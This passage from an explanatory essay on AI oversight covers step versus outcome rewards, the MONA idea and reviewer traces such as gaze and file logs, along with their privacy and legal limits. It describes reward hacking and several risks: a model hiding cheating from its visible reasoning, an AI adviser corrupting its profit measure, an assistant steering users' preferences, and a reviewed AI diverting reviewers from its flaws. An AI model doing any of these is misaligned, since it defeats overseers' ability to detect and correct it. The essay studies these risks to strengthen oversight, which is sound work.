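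The theorem also rests on two assumptions. The first is that the data adequately cover the steps that the newly trained model will take. When a model has to explore and gather its own data, the gap between learning from outcomes and learning from feedback on each step can be much wider. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) found an efficient method for learning from outcomes in many such problems, but they also constructed a two-step problem in which the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward. With feedback on each step, it grows roughly with the square of that number.

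The second assumption is that the total equals the sum of the true step values. The burnt-rolls solution violates it, because it earns full marks with a worthless step. Outcome data could still reveal the trick through problems where it fails, such as 13/39, but could not reveal a bad step that always leads to an approved outcome. The theorem therefore supports using outcome data to get good outcomes, which is a different aim from getting sound reasoning.

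### Step rewards in 2026

Research on step rewards has continued, but much of it aims to avoid human labelling. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists people, automated judges and sampled continuations as common sources of step labels. With sampled continuations, a model finishes the solution many times from a given step. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains that the step's score is the fraction of these attempts that reach the known answer.

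This method can find where a solution goes wrong without human judgement of the steps, but it scores each step by how often continuations from it reach the correct answer. In the burnt-rolls example, almost every continuation after the crossed-out 6s would end in 1/4, so the nonsensical step would get nearly full marks. It might score higher than the correct first step, since some continuations from there might still go wrong.

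Researchers have extended step rewards to images and AI agents, and *BioPRM* (2026) applies them to instructions for biology experiments. But *PRO-Step* (2026) finds that research still concentrates on formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct. The paper adapts step rewards to systems that look up documents, where a judge must also check that the retrieved text supports each step. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), an agent's individual actions are often hard to judge, so developers have to estimate whether they were correct from the eventual outcome.

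Step reward models can also fail on problems harder than those they were trained on. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a study in which existing step reward models typically failed in this way and did worse than general language models asked to criticise each step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* proposes replacing the learned reward model with software that checks each step against fixed rules. These checks are harder to fool, but they require steps written in a precise form, which most advice, planning and argument lacks.

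### The safety argument

There is a safety argument for supervising steps as well as an accuracy argument. Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought made it in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), which contrasts two ways to train an AI business adviser. A developer can reward decisions that turned out to be profitable, or decisions that a well-informed person judges sensible beforehand. Rewarding profit creates an incentive to do anything that raises the measured profit, including corrupting the measurement. Under the second method, corrupting the measurement earns no reward unless the person approves that step.

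Uesato and colleagues make a similar point about an assistant that talks to the same users repeatedly. If it is rewarded for their overall satisfaction, it may learn to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people judge each action separately, later changes in the users' preferences do not increase the reward for the action that caused them. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* notes that this idea is now also called MONA, for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". The model pursues only immediate approval, while the person giving that approval considers the long-term consequences.

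Supervising steps would also allow training on tasks whose outcomes arrive too late. A government can't wait thirty years to learn whether an AI's policy forecast was right, but experts can examine the reasoning behind it now.

The argument applies only if the step rewards don't come from outcomes. Scores from sampled continuations reward whatever leads to the approved result, so they restore the incentive that Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted to remove. For example, an adviser's decision to falsify accounts would score well if the falsified accounts usually showed a profit. The methods that make step labels cheaper therefore often remove their safety advantage.

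Judging steps independently has a different drawback, which is that people have to understand the work. In Uesato and colleagues' example of computer chip design, software can measure a finished layout's power consumption and area, but judging each design decision requires detailed expertise. Ought also acknowledges that training on outcomes tends to win, since it can almost always improve any single measure of performance. In 2023, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* suggested that step supervision could prove both safer and more capable if the results held beyond mathematics. DeepSeek's experience makes that less likely for tasks with answers that software can check. It is much weaker evidence about tasks without such answers, where the safety argument matters most.

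### Reasoning that only looks good

The main difficulty is that step labels apply to what a model writes, which may not be how it reached its answer. Uesato and colleagues point out that most of the computation happens inside the network. A model penalised for crossing out digits might learn to divide properly, or it might keep using the shortcut internally and write "divide both numbers by 16" because that earns approval, and its written steps for 16/64 would look the same in either case.

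Optimisation can therefore make visible reasoning weaker evidence. Suppose a model cheats on 10 tasks in 100 and its written reasoning reveals this in 8 of them. A developer then penalises every solution whose reasoning reveals cheating. The model might stop cheating in those 8 cases, or it might cheat as often as before and stop mentioning it. The reasoning would show no cheating in either case, so the developer would need other evidence to tell which had happened, such as tests on which cheating fails.

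The judge may also reward steps that are merely persuasive, even when the text faithfully reflects the computation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model can learn to "sound correct while becoming less reliable". *VeriGate* (2026) cautions against using step reward models as the main reward, since the models being trained learn to exploit the reward models' systematic errors.

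Wang and colleagues saw this happen when they rewarded a model for critiques that matched human ones. An early version of the reward counted how many of the human points a critique covered, and the model wrote far too many criticisms. Its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. A later version also penalised irrelevant points, but after long training the model began repeating identical criticisms. Its reward for matching the human critiques rose again, while its reward for choosing the right response fell. The researchers then told the judge to check for repetition first, which addresses this particular problem. If they had not also had labels for the right choices, the rising reward for matching critiques would have looked like progress.

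Rewarding only answers avoids direct pressure on the written steps, but developers often want those steps to be readable or harmless. DeepSeek's first model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so the company rewarded a later one for using one language, which slightly reduced performance. To interfere less with the reasoning, DeepSeek based its helpfulness reward only on the final summary. Its harmlessness reward also covered the reasoning, which could teach a model to keep harmful content out of the text without removing it from the computation.

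A developer who wants to detect misconduct by reading a model's visible reasoning therefore has a reason not to train on that reasoning, but step supervision requires training on it. Both uses also require the model to write its reasoning down, which it doesn't have to do for problems it can solve internally.

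## What traces can do for overseeing stronger models

Suppose an AI system writes a payments program with 40 functions, and a human reviewer has an hour to approve or reject it. One function skips a permission check if another function has already run, so a customer who makes two requests in the right order can withdraw someone else's money. Each function looks correct on its own. The reviewer spends most of the hour on the encryption code, where they expect problems, reads the flawed function once at normal speed, and approves the program.

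An eye tracker would accurately record long attention to harmless code and nothing unusual at the flaw. Training a model on the approval would teach it that the program is safe, and adding the gaze data would also teach it to look in the wrong place.

Let F stand for whether the program contains the flaw, L for the reviewer's label and T for the trace. A reviewer who can't perceive the flaw will behave the same way, on average, whether or not it is there, so

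I(F; L, T) = 0

The label and the trace together contain no information about the flaw. Adding more sensors or more reviewers with the same blind spot won't change that. A trace can reveal a flaw only if the flaw affects the reviewer somehow, for example by slowing them down at a line they don't question.

A trace can still show that a judgement is weak, even if it can't identify what the reviewer missed. Suppose the flaw is equally likely to be in any of the 40 functions, and the reviewer read only 28 of them. A second reviewer has time for 12 functions and can either pick them at random or use the trace to find the 12 that the first reviewer didn't read. The table shows the chance of finding the flaw under each approach, assuming the two reviewers' misses are independent.

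| Review | Reviewers notice 60% of flaws in code they read | Reviewers notice 5% |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer only | 42% | 3.5% |
| Second reviewer reads 12 functions at random | 52% | 4.9% |
| Second reviewer reads the 12 unread functions | 60% | 5.0% |

A trace of which code reviewers read is useful when they catch most of the flaws in that code. When they miss nearly all of them, the code they read is almost as likely to contain a flaw as the code they didn't, so the trace adds little. Traces can therefore improve human review where it already works fairly well, but they can't make up for expertise that reviewers lack.

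### Evidence from people checking AI output

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 28 people, mostly students, checked and repaired three Java programs written by GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. An eye tracker recorded which code they were looking at. The code contained 12 known bugs, including one that gave a lion feathers.

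Gaze was only weakly related to success. The balance of time between comments and code had a correlation of 0.10 with fixing the bugs, which amounts to about 1% of the variation and could be chance. (The paper defines this measure as time on code divided by time on comments, but its values and interpretation suggest the reverse.)

Telling participants that an AI had written the code had a larger effect. The half who received this warning fixed 57.7% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% for the others, and spent longer looking (254 seconds of fixations per task, compared with 207). Of the 14 people who received no warning, 11 said they hadn't realised that the code came from an AI. The warning could have caused both the longer looking and the better results, so this doesn't show that looking time identifies a good review. The size of the benefit is also uncertain because there were so few participants.

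Newer evidence is similarly mixed. In the smart-glasses study by Dissanayake and colleagues, time separated caught defects from missed ones better than gaze did. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding* (2026), which combines eye tracking with brain, skin and heart measurements, says evidence is still lacking on how AI assistance affects programmers' physiology and performance.

Expertise makes short looks hard to interpret. According to the survey *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), expert reviewers find more errors than novices with less visual effort. A rule that flagged every brief look would send back much of the best reviewers' work. Comparing each look with the reviewer's usual pace would reduce this problem, but an expert might still need only a moment to see that routine code needs no closer look.

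Shi and colleagues compared people judging safety-relevant items with and without AI help, and found that large increases in time did not consistently improve accuracy. Agreement within their committees of three was also a weak guide to whether a verdict was right. Given one right and one wrong committee verdict at random, the right one would have the higher agreement about 64% of the time. The equivalent figure was 73% for Claude Sonnet's stated confidence in its own answers and 68% for Gemini's.

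Some researchers have tried to estimate the quality of a review from the reviewer's biometric signals. *Quality Evaluation of Modern Code Reviews Through Intelligent Biometric Program Comprehension* proposes a system that uses heart rate, pupil size and gaze to tell reviewers whether to repeat a review and which regions of code they may not have reviewed well. A related system, *Intelligent Biofeedback Augmented Content Comprehension TellBack*, was 83% accurate at classifying whether a passage was difficult for its reader. But reviewers can miss errors in code they find easy. The payments reviewer found the flawed function easy because they didn't see the problem.

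Traces give stronger evidence that a reviewer didn't check something than that they understood it. If a reviewer never displayed a function, they can't have checked it, but a long look at it doesn't show that they understood it.

### Uses in review

#### Weighting labels

Giving more weight to labels that come with signs of confidence is risky when overseeing stronger models, because a fluent output with a hidden flaw may get a quick, confident approval. Most of Dissanayake's programmers were highly confident when they missed a defect. If speed raised a label's weight, quick, mistaken approvals would influence training more than the hesitant judgements of reviewers who noticed something odd.

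It is safer to use the trace only to reduce a label's weight, and only when it shows a clear sign of failure, such as an unopened file. Hesitation should not count against a rejection, since a reviewer who has found a complicated flaw may need a long time to be sure of it.

#### Choosing what needs a second opinion

The best evidence on when to ask for another judgement comes from a system using an AI's confidence instead of human traces. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had people and an AI rater judge whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models was accurate. The AI rater researched each sentence up to 50 times with a search engine, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that reached the same verdict.

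The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, and a majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, which slightly favours the combination.

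This approach has worked less well on other tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, combined human judgements with those of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on problems that included long documents and deceptive conversations. Accuracy rose from 68.9% with the AI alone to 69.3% with the combination. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so choosing perfectly between their answers could have added at most 8.9 points. Those items were also hard to find because the AI's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong.

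Shi and colleagues had more room for improvement, since their committees could have corrected the AI on 12.7% of items. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source of human judgement. Even with the selection rule that did best on the test items for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better single source.

A trace might supply the missing information about which human verdicts to trust. The simplest test would be to add the response times that Shi and colleagues already logged to a selection rule, then check the rule's accuracy on new items. Reading coverage would be a useful second addition.

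A second opinion also has to come from someone who makes different mistakes. In Shi and colleagues' data, errors by the human committees and an AI model correlated at about 0.41, compared with 0.60 for two AI models, Sonnet and Gemini. Adding a person to an AI reviewer may therefore catch more mistakes than adding another AI, even if the person is no more accurate.

#### Detecting approval without reading

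Annotators often skip parts of a response, and programmers can approve code they never opened. Ordinary review software can detect this without an eye tracker by logging which files someone opened and how far they scrolled. Of the uses for traces, this one depends least on interpreting a person's mental state.

The log can only set an upper limit on what the person checked, because someone may leave a function on screen while answering email or scroll through a file without reading it. It still makes the approval more informative. If the log shows that a reviewer displayed 28 of 40 functions, a team could treat the approval as covering those 28 and require another review of the other 12. Likewise, a developer could apply a training label only to the parts of a response that the annotator reached, though nobody seems to have tested whether this produces a better model.

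#### Directing AI help

An AI assistant could also use a trace to identify which parts a reviewer skipped. Whether this improves the review depends on what the assistant then shows. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. In one, raters saw up to three possible answers with reasons. In the other, an AI divided the question into smaller parts and suggested answers to those it was confident about. Jain and colleagues tested many versions of their assistant, including one that showed search results and quoted evidence but no reasoning or verdict. The table shows the change in human accuracy, in percentage points, when the AI's own answer was right and when it was wrong.

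| Help shown | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers with reasons (Shi and colleagues) | +7.3 | −16.1 |
| Smaller questions, many with suggested answers (Shi and colleagues) | +11.5 | −14.4 |
| Search results and evidence only (Jain and colleagues) | +8.0 | +2.5 |

With the first two kinds of help, people agreed with the AI more often, including when it was wrong. Overall accuracy changed by no more than two points, but people made far fewer of the corrections that make human oversight useful. When the AI's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters seldom chose the right one, and they did so only 11% of the time in a set of questions about lying by AI models. Showing evidence without a verdict avoided this harm, although the gain of 2.5 points where the AI was wrong could be chance. The experiments used different tasks, and Shi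 and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't establish that the help caused the changes.

The combination tested by Jain and colleagues reached 91.3% accuracy when raters got evidence-only help on the low-confidence sentences. Some of the improvement over the earlier 89.3% may have come from practice, because the later raters came from the same pool. In a third round, individual raters without help were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% in the first round. By then the evidence no longer made a clear difference, and showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

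An assistant guided by a trace should therefore point to unread code or supply relevant evidence, and leave the verdict to the reviewer. *GazePrinter* (2026) describes a prototype that made programmers' reviews more efficient by displaying links between the code under review and related code elsewhere. This kind of help suits the payments program, where the flaw is visible only when someone considers two functions together. A log could show which pairs the reviewer had compared, but 40 functions form 780 pairs, so the assistant would still have to work out which ones matter.

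A reviewer also shouldn't rely on the AI under review to make that choice, because it could direct them away from its mistakes. A list of unopened files comes from the reviewer's behaviour and the software's log, so the AI can't easily alter it.

### When the trace becomes the target

A trace that predicts good work can stop predicting it once people or models benefit from changing it. Suppose a developer rewards a chatbot for the time users spend reading its responses. At a third of a second per word, a 40-word answer takes about 13 seconds to read and a 400-word answer takes more than two minutes, so the longer answer gets more reward even if both contain the same information. Dividing reading time by length would remove the incentive to write longer answers but create an incentive to use odd or confusing wording, which also slows readers down.

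Recommender systems have already run into this problem. YouTube favoured videos that people clicked on, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it began to favour videos that people kept watching, and it later added surveys because long viewing didn't always mean that viewers were satisfied. In 2023, Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's engagement-based feed contained more angry and hostile political posts than a chronological feed did, and that users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected.

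Chang and colleagues describe their method as training chatbots to produce responses that users are more likely to point at with the mouse. One round of this training had no obvious ill effect, and the answers became slightly shorter. Their model had learned from users' actual choices which mouse movements went with approval. Over many rounds, however, the chatbot could learn to elicit those movements for other reasons, so the developer would need to keep collecting users' choices as a check.

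Using traces only to filter approvals creates a weaker version of the same pressure. If a developer discards approvals from reviewers who skipped a section, training will favour outputs that reviewers read in full and still approve, including some with flaws that look harmless when read. This happens even if the model has no information about the eye tracker, because training reinforces whatever passes the filter. As with a model's visible reasoning, a developer who wants to use a trace to detect problems has a reason to keep it out of training. The developer could reserve some reviews for auditing and train on neither their labels nor their traces.

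Annotators can also change their behaviour more deliberately. They can wait before clicking if they know that fast work looks careless, or hurry if their employer expects a certain number of items per hour. In 2024, the bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees over allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity to appear to be working. An annotator can just as easily fake reading a response by scrolling to the end.

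Hurrying particularly harms methods that treat speed as a sign of a strong preference. In the drift-diffusion model, if pressure to work faster halves an annotator's threshold from 1 to 0.5 while the drift stays at 2, the annotator chooses the worse option 12% of the time instead of 2%, yet these methods' estimate of the preference doubles.

Managers may also use the measurements for other purposes. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes a pharmacist whose managers counted and timed her appointments, then told her to keep them shorter. If annotation companies used response times this way, they would change the behaviour the times were meant to measure.

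### Cost, privacy and law

The effort of collecting a trace depends mainly on how detailed it must be. Tang and colleagues tested people one at a time in a room with fixed lighting, and recalibrated the eye tracker before each task because its measurements drift. Each session took about two hours. Webcams remove the need for a laboratory but produce more unusable data. Chang and colleagues discarded 9.4% of tasks even after requiring workers to pass a calibration test. Logging which files a reviewer opens adds almost no work to a review. A more detailed trace therefore has to reveal a good deal more to be worth collecting.

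Gaze also reveals information unrelated to the annotation. *GazeCopilot* (2025), which uses programmers' gaze to direct an AI coding assistant, warns that gaze data can expose a person's intentions, emotional state and the content of their work. Eye-movement patterns can help identify individuals, and conditions such as Parkinson's disease can alter these patterns. Removing names from the recordings may therefore not make them anonymous.

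Gaze can also indicate emotions, which is a practical concern. *A Multimodal Approach Combining Biometrics and Self-Report Instruments for Monitoring Stress* (2025) describes an experiment by Vrzakova and colleagues with 37 professional developers. Gaze during code review predicted whether the developers reported positive or negative feelings with 85.8% accuracy, and high or low arousal with 76.6%. An employer could record gaze to check whether someone had read the code and later use the same recordings to infer how they felt about it.

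Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use biometric data to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the safety exception to protecting life and health, so a general aim of making AI safer would probably not qualify. The Act's preamble lists surprise and satisfaction among the emotions it covers, but excludes physical states such as fatigue.

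Training methods that infer annotators' emotions from traces could be illegal in European workplaces. Examples include estimating satisfaction from brain signals or surprise from pupils. Recording which files a reviewer opened doesn't involve inferring emotion, but the legal status of estimating doubt from eye movements is less clear. EU data-protection law also gives health data special protection, and regulators seldom regard employees' consent as freely given, because refusing an employer can harm the employee.

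Meta's attempt to collect traces from its own staff met strong resistance. In April 2026, the company announced the Model Capability Initiative, a tool that would record what employees typed and clicked as training data for its AI models. Meta argued that AI agents need "real examples of how people actually use" computers, and said it would use the data only for training (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). More than 1,500 people signed a workers' petition. In early June, the company let employees pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption.

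Later that month, Meta paused the programme because it had left sensitive data visible to the whole company (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program after it let the whole company*). In September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described the programme as suspended. The programme was meant to record people using computers, not judging an AI's work, but detailed traces from reviewers would carry the same risk of exposure.

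Research on oversight has not always protected its participants well. De Langis and colleagues and Chang and colleagues both obtained ethics approval and participants' consent. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ethics review or explicit consent procedure, although some of their tasks included potentially harmful material. They also stored participants' identifiers with their ratings and did not tell participants how the study would use their data.

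Collecting less data would reduce both the privacy risk and the incentive to cheat. Review software could work out locally which functions the reviewer had displayed, send only that list, and delete the detailed record. If the employer also agreed not to use the list to set pay or judge performance, reviewers would have less reason to scroll through code without reading it.
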